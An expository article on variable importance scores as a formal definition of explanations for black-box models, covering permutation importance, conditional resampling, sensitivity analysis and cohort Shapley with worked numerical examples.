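# Variable importance scores as a statistical definition of explanations for black-box models

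## An explanation defined as an expected change in a model's output

A variable importance score measures how much one input matters to a statistical or machine-learning model. Statisticians and engineers have computed such scores for decades. More recently, some researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make complicated models understandable, have proposed using these scores to define explanations. They define an explanation of a model as the expected change in some summary of its output when one of its inputs is disturbed.

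A model here is a function f that takes the values of several variables (also called features or covariates), such as a loan applicant's income, age and past debts, and returns a prediction of an outcome, such as whether the applicant will repay. A learning algorithm chooses f to keep the average loss low on past cases with known outcomes. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. People call a model a black box when they can query it with inputs but do not use its internal workings. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) also applies the term to models whose workings may be open to inspection but are too complex for a person to understand, and gives random forests and neural networks as typical examples.

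### Definitions in words

Researchers have published many methods for explaining black boxes but agree much less on what the methods should deliver. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) observed that each approach tends to use its own definition of explanation, sometimes without stating it. They define an explanation as "an 'interface' between humans and a decision maker" that accurately imitates the decision maker and that humans can understand. *Fairwashing* (2019) adopts this definition nearly unchanged. The survey *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) acknowledges that explanation is hard to define and describes it as a tool that helps people understand certain aspects of a model, also meant to serve as an interface.

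In *Statistics and explainability*, Valentina Ghidini (2024) objects that programmers and mathematicians cannot use such definitions, because they don't specify what an interface is mathematically or how to obtain one. She makes the same objection to Ciatto and colleagues' definition of explaining as "producing a more interpretable object X' out of a less interpretable one", which sounds algebraic but does not specify what form the new object takes or how to construct it.

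Half of the definition given by Guidotti and colleagues, fidelity to the black box, can be measured once someone has chosen the form of the explanation. If the explanation is a small decision tree trained to imitate the black box, fidelity is how often the two agree. But the definition doesn't specify a tree, and would equally allow a heat map or a paragraph of text. The other half, that the explanation be understandable, has no agreed measure. Guidotti and colleagues report that some works approximate it by the size of the explanation, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules.

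The lack of a shared definition becomes a practical problem when two methods disagree. If one tool ranks income as the most important variable in a loan model and another ranks age first, a bank would want to know which tool is wrong. But neither can be wrong unless both are meant to compute the same stated quantity.

### The formula

Ghidini finds a more usable starting point in a 2020 survey by Das and Rad, who describe an explanation as information about how relevant each feature of an input is to the model's output. Statisticians already have formulas for that, under the name of variable importance measures. She therefore proposes to define the explanation of a model f with respect to a variable $X_j$ as

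$$I_f(X_j) = E\left[\, d\big(s_f(X_j),\, s_f(\tilde{X}_j)\big) \right]$$

Here $X_j$ is the variable under examination, or a group of variables treated as one, such as all the columns that encode an address. $\tilde{X}_j$ is the same variable after a perturbation, which replaces its value with another according to some rule. Ghidini's examples are adding random noise and shuffling the values across cases. The summary statistic $s_f$ is the chosen aspect of the model's output, such as the prediction itself or the loss. The notation shows only $X_j$ inside the brackets, but the model still takes all its inputs, and the other variables keep their original values.

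The function d turns the values of the summary statistic before and after the perturbation into one number, most simply by subtraction. E is the expectation, or the average over very many random draws. In her full version, Ghidini adds a subscript to E to show which variables are drawn. The result, $I_f(X_j)$, is the variable's score.

The f in the score refers to one particular model, and a variable's score can differ between two models of the same data. A textbook chapter, *Variable's Importance*, compares several models of apartment prices. Shuffling the year of construction left a linear model's typical error unchanged at about 282 but raised a random forest's from about 803 to 852.

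### A score worked out by hand

A small artificial example makes the formula concrete. Take two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each following a standard normal distribution: a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Let the two have a correlation of 0.6. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables keep to a straight line; at 0.6, cases in which $X_1$ lies one unit above its mean have an $X_2$ that lies, on average, 0.6 above its own. The outcome is

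$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. The model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2$. It has learned the true relation perfectly and errs only by the noise, so its expected squared error is 1. Nobody needs an explanation of a model this simple. It is useful because one can calculate the right answer, while still treating f as something one may only query.

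Shuffling $X_1$ amounts to giving every case a value $\tilde{X}_1$ drawn from the overall distribution of $X_1$ without regard to $X_2$. A case with $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 0.5$ and noise 0.3 has an outcome of 2.8 and a prediction of 2.5, so its squared error is 0.09. If the shuffle gives this case the value −0.4, the prediction drops to −0.3 and the squared error rises to 9.61. If it gives the case 1.1 instead, the prediction is 2.7 and the squared error falls to 0.01. Because a shuffle can improve a single prediction by chance, the definition uses an average.

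The average is easy to find. After the shuffle the model's error is

$$Y - f(\tilde{X}_1, X_2) = 2(X_1 - \tilde{X}_1) + \varepsilon$$

since $X_2$ cancels. $X_1$ and $\tilde{X}_1$ are independent draws with variance 1 each, so their difference has variance 2. Squaring the error and averaging gives 4 × 2 + 1 = 9; the cross term between the difference and the noise averages to zero. The expected squared error has gone from 1 to 9, and the score of $X_1$ is 8. The same steps for $X_2$, whose coefficient is 1, give 2 + 1 = 3 and a score of 2.

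The coefficient of $X_1$ is twice that of $X_2$, but $X_1$'s score is four times as large because the squared error squares the coefficient. The correlation of 0.6 does not affect the scores, which would still be 8 and 2 if the variables were independent.

### What a definition makes possible

Ghidini lists four gaps in research on explanations. The missing definition is the first, and she traces the other three back to it.

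Defining an explanation by a formula also makes it possible to prove theoretical guarantees. Popular methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case, consist of a procedure and a plausible account of why it works. Ghidini notes that they usually come without proof that the quantity they estimate exists, that they estimate it correctly, or that more data brings them closer to it. A formula turns these into ordinary mathematical questions. For example, if $X_1$ had infinite variance, the expected squared error after shuffling would also be infinite, and there would be no score to estimate. If the score does exist, it can be estimated by averaging over the observed cases, and under standard conditions the law of large numbers ensures that this average converges to the true value as the number of cases grows. Ghidini would also like proofs that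 the estimates follow a bell curve in large samples, but leaves these to future work.

The third gap is in evaluation. Without a true value to compare an explanation with, researchers often ask people whether it looks right. In Ghidini's example, judges accept an explanation of a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs if it highlights the pixels showing the animal, but the model may be using something else. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled animals as wolves solely because there was snow in the background. A truthful explanation would highlight the snow, and a human judge might well mark it wrong. A defined score avoids this problem because researchers can simulate data for which they know the score's true value. In the example above, a tool meant to estimate the shuffling score of $X_1$ is wrong if it keeps returning 5 however many cases it gets.

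The condition in that sentence matters because a tool that estimates some other quantity may return 5 and be correct. The definition therefore shifts disagreements between methods from whether an answer is right to whether it answers the right question. Ghidini somewhat overstates the case when she writes that the approach removes the need for human studies. A paragraph later she grants that a good explanation might also have to be useful, and that measuring usefulness may involve people. Her first claim holds for correctness, which is a narrower question than whether the number explains anything.

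The fourth gap is uncertainty. Most explanation methods return a single answer with no indication of how much it would change with other data. *Variable's Importance* illustrates the problem with a random forest that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. Two of the variables swap ranks when the scores are averaged over ten shuffles of each variable instead of computed from one. Standard statistical remedies for this instability include the bootstrap, which Ghidini recommends. It draws many new datasets from the original by sampling its cases with replacement, recomputes the score on each, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the results.

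### Two older lines of work

Ghidini says that the approach is not novel and calls the formula "just one (flexible) possibility" among statistical definitions of explanation; others could use variances, quantiles or whole probability distributions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, which appeared in February 2024, two months before her paper, similarly describes explanation algorithms as statistics of functions. On this account, an explanation algorithm summarizes a model, much as a maximum reduces a whole probability distribution to one number.

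One precursor of the formula is permutation importance, which produced the scores 8 and 2 and was introduced by Breiman (2001) in *Random Forests*. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, that vote on the answer. Breiman thought forests accurate but "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go", and he wanted to know which variables mattered to their predictions. Each tree's resample leaves out about a third of the cases, so he could test the tree on those cases without a separate test set. He shuffled the values of one variable among a tree's left-out cases, sent the cases down the tree again and recorded the classes it now assigned. After doing this for all the trees, he compared the majority vote on each case with the true class. The variable's importance was the percentage increase in the error rate.

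In data on 435 members of the US Congress, with 16 yes-or-no votes as the variables and party as the outcome, shuffling one vote tripled the error. A forest that used only this vote did about as well as one that used all 16. In Breiman's diabetes data, shuffling ranked variable 2 first, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all the variables. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman, who called his approach "only a beginning", explained that variable 8 repeats some of the information in variable 2. The forest relies on both, so shuffling either one raises the error, but adding one to a forest that already has the other helps little. A variable can therefore score high because the model relies on it, even if a model trained without it would do almost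 as well.

The procedure works for any model, not only forests, and *Variable's Importance* credits this general version to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018). It computes the model's loss on the original data, shuffles one variable, computes the loss of the model's new predictions, and reports the difference between the two losses or their ratio. Because the shuffle is random, the chapter advises repeating it several times.

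The other ancestor is sensitivity analysis, which comes from people who build computer simulations. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the study of how to allocate the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its inputs. For example, an engineer who simulates a nuclear waste store does not know exactly how fast groundwater moves or how quickly the containers corrode, and wants to find out which of these unknowns causes most of the spread in the results. The timeline suggests 1905 as a starting date, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables that are not linearly related. It continues through Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s to the 1980s, when computers became fast enough to run a complex model on many randomly chosen inputs.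 In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the field's best-known scores, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations.

*A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) describes the usual procedure. An engineer draws the inputs at random, runs the model, and assigns each input a number for its contribution to the variability of the output. The model may be a set of physical equations or a machine-learning algorithm. Breiman's procedure measures errors, so it requires the true classes, but this one requires only the model and an assumed distribution of the inputs.

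Sensitivity analysis and machine-learning interpretability had little contact. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers redeveloped several of its tools without giving full credit. Scoring variables in groups, for instance, became a topic in machine learning only recently, after decades of use in sensitivity analysis. Ghidini's work draws on both fields. She wrote a paper with Emanuele Borgonovo on explaining classifiers by measures of statistical association, and she cites it in support of her formula. Tarantola and colleagues single out Borgonovo for earlier work, published in 2016, that brought several families of sensitivity measures under what he and his co-authors called a common rationale.

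### Four choices the formula leaves open

Ghidini considers flexibility a merit of her definition and notes that different choices of d and $s_f$ give endlessly many ways to measure a variable's impact. Because of this flexibility, the formula gives a number only after someone has made four choices.

The first thing to specify is the perturbation, which is the rule for replacing the value of $X_j$. In the example, shuffling $X_1$ gave a score of 8. With the same model, data and loss, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to $X_1$ instead raises the expected squared error by only 0.04.

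The analyst must next choose which aspect of the output to summarise and how to measure the change in it, and these two choices interact. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes a quantity of interest that depends on the model's output, and gives the output's variance as one example. If the analyst chooses the prediction itself and measures the change by subtraction, the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both exactly 0, because the increases and decreases caused by shuffling cancel on average. If the analyst squares the change before averaging, the scores are again 8 and 2, but the calculation no longer uses Y.

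The last blank is the average, which Ghidini allows to run over $X_j$ itself, as in sensitivity analysis, or over all the other variables. Permutation importance fits neither description exactly, because it averages over complete cases, including their outcomes, and over the shuffled values. *Do not explain without context* (2021) points out that averaging the effects of perturbations relies implicitly on the distribution of the data. For example, the shuffling score of $X_1$ in the model $2x_1 + x_2$ rises from 8 to 32 when the same model is applied to a population in which $X_1$ has a variance of 4 instead of 1.

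## How the input is perturbed

The value that replaces $X_j$ may be a fixed number, the real value plus noise, another case's value, or a value that is plausible given the case's other inputs. Everything else about the case, including its outcome, stays the same. For the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with squared error, the score of $X_1$ is between 0.04 and 8, depending on the replacement.

### Constants and added noise

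The simplest replacement is the same constant for every case. A lender would do this to its own model if its application form stopped asking for income and its software filled in the average. The score of income is then the rise in the average loss. In the example the mean of $X_1$ is 0, so the model's error becomes

$$Y - f(0, X_2) = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$$

and its expected square is 4 + 1 = 5. Before the change it was 1, so the score of $X_1$ is 4. The same calculation for $X_2$ gives 1.

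The result depends on the constant. Replacing $X_1$ by some other number c gives a score of $4(1 + c^2)$, which is 8 for c = 1 and 20 for c = 2. Some analysts use 0, which is the mean here but would be an unrealistic value for a patient's weight. A fixed rule can also give a score of 0 to a variable that the model uses. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts $x(1 - x)$. Replacing every x by 1 − x leaves every prediction unchanged, so x scores 0 even though it is the model's only variable.

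Adding noise moves the real value a little. If the noise has variance v, the score of $X_1$ is 4v and the score of $X_2$ is v. The analyst can use these scores to find out how much imprecise measurement would hurt the predictions. The analyst has to choose v, preferably in proportion to the spread of each variable. Otherwise the score of income would depend on whether the data record it in pounds or pence.

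Small noise shows only how the model behaves near observed cases. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, describe a model whose predictions jump at a certain value of a variable, with no observed case close to that value. Methods based on the model's slope at the observed cases then find almost no effect, even if the jump is large. Methods that add noise too small to move a case past that value have the same problem. Some researchers therefore keep small changes separate from shuffling. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) reserves the term "perturbation-based" for small or infinitesimal changes, whereas shuffling also counts as a perturbation in Ghidini's formula.

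### Shuffling and conditional resampling

Shuffling, which produced the scores 8 and 2, amounts to drawing a new constant for every case. Averaging $4(1 + c^2)$ over the values c that $X_1$ takes gives 4 × (1 + 1) = 8, which is twice the score for the mean because the replacement now varies as much as the original. A high shuffling score for income means that the lender's predictions would be worse if each application carried some other applicant's income.

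The replacement value may come from a very different applicant. Conditional resampling draws the replacement for $X_j$ only from cases with the same values of the other variables. A 22-year-old without debts would get the income of another 22-year-old without debts. The score then measures what income adds to the information in age and debts.

In the example, cases with a given value of $X_2$ have values of $X_1$ that follow a normal distribution with mean $0.6X_2$ and variance 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The case with $X_2 = 0.5$ therefore gets a replacement centred on 0.3 instead of 0. The real value and its replacement each equal $0.6X_2$ plus a remainder of variance 0.64, and the two remainders are independent. Subtracting one value from the other cancels the $0.6X_2$ and leaves a difference with variance 2 × 0.64 = 1.28. Multiplying this variance by the squared coefficients gives a score of 4 ×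 1.28 = 5.12 for $X_1$ and 1.28 for $X_2$.

| Perturbation | What replaces $X_1$ | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | its mean, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Added noise, variance 0.01 | the real value plus noise | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shuffling | a draw from the overall distribution of $X_1$ | 8 | 2 |
| Conditional resampling | a draw from the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$ | 5.12 | 1.28 |

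The correlation of 0.6 lowers only the last pair of scores, which come from the conditional draw. The constant, the added noise and the shuffled value do not depend on $X_2$, and because the model adds its two terms, $X_2$ cancels from the change in the prediction. A conditional draw keeps the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ predicts, which is 36% of its variance, and redraws the remaining 64%, so the scores are 64% of 8 and 64% of 2. With a correlation of 0.9 they would be 1.52 and 0.38. Both approach 0 as the correlation approaches 1, although the model still uses both variables as much as before.

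Hooker and colleagues prove the general result for linear models fitted by least squares. Per case, the expected shuffling score is twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance. The conditional score uses the same formula, but with the variance that remains once the other variables are known. An analyst can therefore undo the discount by dividing the conditional score by the fraction of variance that remains, here 0.64, but they warn that this is exact only for linear models. Correlation can also affect shuffling scores if the model multiplies variables. For an outcome of $X_1X_2$ plus noise and the model $f = x_1x_2$, shuffling $X_1$ gives a score of 2 when the variables are independent and 2.72 when their correlation is 0.6.

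The schemes can rank variables differently, although $X_1$ scores four times as high as $X_2$ in every row of the table. Suppose that the outcome and the model also contain a third variable, independent of the other two, with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.9. It scores 1.62 under both shuffling and conditional resampling. $X_2$ scores 2 under shuffling and 1.28 under conditional resampling, so only conditional resampling ranks the third variable above $X_2$.

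The better ranking depends on the purpose of the score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. Someone who wants to know what each variable contributes on its own may prefer a method that lowers the scores to account for this overlap, but someone who only wants to predict the price may not, since both variables are useful predictors.

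### Conditioning on some of the variables

The analyst can also condition on only some of the other variables, an approach König and colleagues proposed in 2021 as relative feature importance. The replacement values keep their usual relation to the chosen variables but lose their relation to the rest.

Suppose the data in the example also contain a variable Z that the model does not use, equal to 0.8 times $X_1$ plus independent noise of variance 0.36. Conditioning on nothing, which is the same as shuffling, gives $X_1$ a score of 8. The score falls to 5.12 when we condition on $X_2$, to 2.88 when we condition on Z, and to 2.40 when we condition on both. If Z is the income applicants state and $X_1$ is the income their employers confirm, a lender could use the score of 2.88 to decide whether confirmation is worth the effort.

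In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) present a version of conditional shuffling for random forests with an adjustable threshold. The threshold can make the score more "partial", meaning that it takes more account of the other variables, or more "marginal", meaning that it is closer to plain shuffling. This makes scores harder to compare, because two analysts who use different thresholds are estimating different quantities.

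### Combinations that never occur

Shuffling one of two correlated variables creates pairs of values that are rare or absent in real data. In the example, about 0.17% of real cases have $X_1$ above 1 and $X_2$ below −1, compared with 2.5% of cases after shuffling. If the correlation were 0.9, fewer than one real case in a million would have such values, but the share after shuffling would still be 2.5%.

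Perturbing real variables can produce absurd inputs. Hooker and colleagues point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender requires predictions about pregnant men. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the further examples of people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose lowest oxygen level is above their average. Replacing a value with a constant can cause the same problem, since the average income may not fit the rest of an application. Conditioning on only a few variables can also produce values that conflict with the others.

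This problem doesn't affect the scores of 8 and 2, because $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ is the true relation and is correct for any pair of values. A fitted model may be wrong for combinations that never occurred in the training data, because they didn't contribute to the loss that the learning algorithm kept low. Its predictions for them depend largely on how the algorithm happens to be designed. Using a model on such combinations is called extrapolation.

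Scores from shuffling can become arbitrary in the extreme case where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal. The models $2x_1 + x_2$, $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ would then make the same prediction for every real case, but shuffling $X_1$ would give it a score of 8 in $2x_1 + x_2$, 18 in $3x_1$ and 0 in $3x_2$. Conditional resampling would give 0 in all three, since $X_2$ already determines $X_1$. Querying a model on combinations that never occur also lets its owner manipulate the scores by changing the model's answers there, without affecting any real decision.

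Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data for which they knew the right ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Five variables had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two variables, both with a coefficient of 1, could be correlated. In each of 50 simulations with 2,000 cases, they trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, and ranked the variables by their shuffling scores.

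When the first two variables were independent, all three kinds of model ranked the variables correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above the three other variables with the same coefficient, and often above the variable with a coefficient of 1.2. The problem thus requires both correlated variables and a flexible model, but Hooker and colleagues note that this combination is very common in practice.

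In a further experiment, the pair's coefficients were lowered to 0.8, so that each variable should have had an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. When the correlation was weak, the pair's excess rank disappeared in larger datasets. When the correlation was strong, the excess shrank, but the average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 cases.

They found the source of the excess by using a simpler outcome, $x_1$ plus noise, and a second variable, $x_2$, that had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ but no influence on the outcome. Nearly all of the 200 training cases had similar values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. A decision tree divides the space of inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. A box that covers an empty corner, such as high $x_1$ with low $x_2$, must also cover a region that contains data. Depending on the tree's splits, that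 region may hold cases where both variables are high or cases where both are low. Changing $x_2$ alone therefore changes the forest's prediction, and a variable without influence receives a positive score. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one trained network to the next.

The researchers found a similar disagreement in a real dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and measured the error of an already trained forest, but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data first. An analyst who used the shuffling scores to select variables might have kept temperature and discarded the year, and the researchers suggest this could have harmed the later analysis.

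How serious this problem is for shuffling depends on what one wants to learn. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, called the methods flawed. The later version is more careful. It accepts that ignoring the correlation may be appropriate in some applications, and mainly criticises shuffling a fitted model's inputs to learn about the true relation behind the data. It sets aside the "model audit", in which the analyst only wants to summarise how a given fitted model behaves. For an audit, predictions in regions without data are part of the model's behaviour, though perhaps no one will ever encounter them.

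*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) identified two reasons why forests give correlated variables high scores. The trees are more likely to split on these variables, and shuffling then gives them an additional advantage. A different perturbation can remove the advantage from shuffling, but it can't change which variables the trees have selected. A letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, accordingly describes a high shuffling score for a variable with no effect of its own as "not outright wrong". Such a score may still surprise users who expect it to behave like a regression coefficient.

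Reyero Lobo and colleagues are more optimistic about shuffling. They prove that for the ideal predictor, under common assumptions about the noise and the loss, constants, shuffling and conditional resampling all give a score of zero to exactly those variables that add no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. They also expect trained models to learn to ignore such variables as the data grow, so that extrapolating along them does no harm. The forests trained on 200 cases had evidently not yet learned to do so. The theorem also covers only which scores are zero, so it does not guarantee that the variables that do matter are ranked correctly.

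### Staying close to real cases

Conditional resampling avoids impossible combinations of input values if the analyst knows the conditional distribution. Hooker and colleagues knew it in their simulations because they had generated the data, and the conditional scores gave the same ranking for forests, networks and linear models. They add that the distribution will "rarely if ever" be known in practice. The analyst must usually estimate it with another model, which explains their subtitle, "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model".

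Strobl and colleagues use each tree in the forest to divide the cases into cells, based on its split points for the variables other than $X_j$. They then shuffle $X_j$ only within a cell, so that each replacement comes from a roughly similar case. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a more general method, which predicts $X_j$ from the other variables and adds the prediction error of a randomly chosen case. In the example, the method predicts $X_1$ as $0.6X_2$ and adds a random remainder with variance 0.64. It assumes that the errors are equally spread for all values of the other variables. If they are not, the analyst needs something more elaborate, such as a deep neural network or a sampler designed for the particular field.

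A bad sampler can still produce impossible combinations. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that scores for variables that add no information still approach zero if either the predictive model or the sampler is correct, which makes conditional samplers attractive for statistical tests. For other variables, errors in the sampler carry over into the score.

The scores can also be unstable. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) compared variables strongly associated with the outcome. When each tree could choose among three or eight variables at a split, the conditional scores of the uncorrelated variables were higher than those of the correlated ones, and varied widely. The researchers regard the higher scores as inconsistent with the model that generated the data. But a conditional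 score is supposed to be lower for correlated variables, as 5.12 is lower than 8, so the gap alone doesn't show that anything went wrong, while the variability is a clearer drawback.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to treat strongly correlated variables as one group and shuffle them together. Each case then receives both values from the same other case, so the pair always occurs in the data. In the example, the joint score of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 14.8, twice the variance of $2X_1 + X_2$. This is more than the sum of the two shuffling scores and more than double the sum of the conditional ones. Hooker and colleagues recommend examining pairs, though with retraining, because the individual scores don't measure how much two variables contribute together. However, a group score can't separate the contributions of the variables within the group.

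Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, create no new cases at all. They keep the real cases and the model's predictions for them, but give some cases more weight than others until the weighted average of $X_j$ reaches a chosen target. Many sets of weights would achieve this. Entropic projection selects the one that changes the data least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Relative to an ordinary weight of 1, the weight of case i is

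$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{\xi x_i}}{Z(\xi)}$$

where $x_i$ is the case's value of $X_j$, $Z(\xi)$ is the average of $e^{\xi x}$ over all cases, and the analyst adjusts ξ until the weighted average is on target. To raise the mean of $X_1$ in the example from 0 to 0.5, a case with $X_1 = 1$ gets a weight of about 1.45 and a case with $X_1 = -1$ about 0.54. The weights are quick to compute, and the model needs no further queries. The target must lie between the smallest and largest observed values, so the method can't explore what would happen beyond them.

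However, reweighting changes what the result means. Real cases with a high $X_1$ tend to have a high $X_2$ as well, so raising the mean of $X_1$ by 0.5 also raises the mean of $X_2$ by 0.3. The average prediction rises by 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3, of which 0.3 comes from $X_2$. The expected squared error stays at 1, because the inputs are still correct and the model is equally accurate for all cases. The change in loss for $X_1$ is therefore 0, although its shuffling score is 8.

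Mase and colleagues' cohort Shapley method also uses only observed combinations. It explains the prediction for one target case at a time. It starts with all cases, then narrows the set, or cohort, to those that resemble the target on one variable, then on two, and so on. The method credits each variable with the change in the cohort's average prediction when that variable is added. Because this change depends on the order in which variables are added, the method averages over all possible orders, following the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

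The user has to decide what counts as resembling the target, and the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of variables. However, the method needs only a list of cases with their predictions, not access to the model. It can also assign importance to a variable that the model does not use.

### Destroying information and supplying it

Cohorts and weights can give credit to an unused variable because they supply information about $X_j$ rather than remove it. Constants, noise, shuffling and conditional draws remove information, since the model has to predict without the real value of $X_j$. Sensitivity analysts often supply information by fixing $X_j$ at some value, letting the other variables vary as they normally would given that value, and observing how the distribution of the output changes. Narrowing a cohort to cases with a certain income does the same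 with real data.

The two operations give different results if one changes the model in the example to $f = 2x_1$, so that $X_2$ is unused but still has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$. Destroying $X_2$ changes no prediction, whatever value replaces it, so the score is 0. But a person who learns that $X_2$ is 1 can expect $X_1$ to be 0.6 and the output to be 1.2, rather than 0 for both. Each additional unit of $X_2$ raises the expected output by another 1.2. Knowing $X_2$ also makes the output less uncertain, lowering its variance from 4 to 2.56.

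When the model uses both variables, as in $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, learning that $X_1$ is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 2.6, and learning that $X_2$ is 1 raises it to 2.2. The two variables are therefore nearly equally informative about the output, even though $X_1$ scores four times as high as $X_2$ in every row of the table above.

A variable can also matter to the model but seem uninformative when supplied. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, the outcome is their product plus noise, and the model is $f = x_1x_2$. Learning $X_1$ leaves the expected output at 0 because $X_2$ has mean 0, but shuffling $X_1$ raises the expected squared error by 2.

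Ghidini's formula can either destroy or supply information about $X_j$. To destroy it, one replaces a case's value of $X_j$, as in the scores above. To supply it, one can define $s_f(X_j)$ as the expected output given $X_j$, or as the output's whole distribution given $X_j$, and compare this with the same quantity when $X_j$ is unknown. Two scores with the same formula and name may therefore treat an unused variable in opposite ways.

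This matters in audits for discrimination. Mase and colleagues apply cohort Shapley to COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its developers trained it without race as an input, so replacing a defendant's recorded race can't change the prediction, and any score for race based on such replacements will be 0. But race may be associated with the inputs that COMPAS does use, and cohort Shapley can detect that association. Mase and colleagues consider this property desirable but acknowledge that it is controversial. An auditor needs it to look for differences in how the algorithm treats Black and white defendants, but not to confirm that the algorithm doesn't take race as an input.

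## Which aspect of the output is summarised

Even with a fixed perturbation, the score depends on the summary statistic $s_f$. For the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, squared errors and squared changes in the prediction both gave shuffling scores of 8 and 2, but they agree only because the model is exactly right.

### Accuracy and use

Suppose that the outcome is $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, but the learning algorithm has picked up a coincidence in its training data and returned the model

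$$f = x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

Here $X_2$ is independent of both $X_1$ and the noise, and all three have variance 1. The model's error is $\varepsilon - 0.5X_2$, with an expected square of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Shuffling $X_2$ turns the error into $\varepsilon - 0.5\tilde{X}_2$, whose expected square is also 1.25, so $X_2$ scores 0 if the score is the increase in expected squared error. But the individual predictions change by $0.5(\tilde{X}_2 - X_2)$, so $X_2$ scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if the score is the expected square of this change. $X_1$ scores 2 on both measures.

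A loss-based score measures how much a variable helps the model to predict the outcome, whereas a prediction-based score measures how much the model uses the variable, whether or not this makes its predictions more accurate. If $X_2$ described an applicant's neighbourhood and had a loss-based score of 0, rejected applicants could still rightly complain that the lender's model based its predictions on where they live.

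$X_2$ makes the model less accurate even though its score is 0. If the lender replaces $X_2$ with its mean, the expected squared error falls from 1.25 to 1. Shuffling doesn't detect this because it replaces one irrelevant value with another.

In a linear model with independent variables of variance 1, shuffling a variable changes the prediction by 2b² in mean square and raises the expected squared error by 2ab, where a is the variable's coefficient in the true relation and b is its coefficient in the model.

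| True coefficient a | Model's coefficient b | Mean squared change in prediction | Rise in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The model uses the variable equally strongly in the last three rows, but the loss-based score ranges from −1 to 1. The score is negative in the last row because the model has the direction of the effect wrong, so a random value gives a lower loss than the real one.

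For any model, the two scores are related by

$$E[(Y - \tilde{f})^2] - E[(Y - f)^2] = E[(f - \tilde{f})^2] + 2E[(Y - f)(f - \tilde{f})]$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the prediction after the perturbation. The last term vanishes if the model's errors have nothing to do with its inputs, as with the true conditional mean. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove an equality of this kind for one family of scores and call the distinction between variance-based and loss-based methods artificial. Their reason is that a prediction-based formula also depends on the outcome, through the model that learned from it. This is convincing if the model only stands in for the true relation. Someone auditing the lender's actual model, with its unjustified $0.5x_2$, still needs the distinction.

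The two kinds of score also need different data. A lender can compute changes in predictions for everyone who applied, but it can compute losses only for the applicants it accepted, because it never finds out whether those it rejected would have repaid.

Predictions can be summarised by a curve instead of a single number. Hooker and colleagues discuss partial dependence plots, which Friedman introduced in 2001. The analyst sets $X_j$ to the same value for every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. For $X_2$ in the model $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the curve is a straight line with slope 0.5. The curve shows the direction of the effect, which squaring removes. However, averaging can hide effects that differ between cases. For example, the curve is flat for the model $x_1x_2$ when the variables have mean 0.

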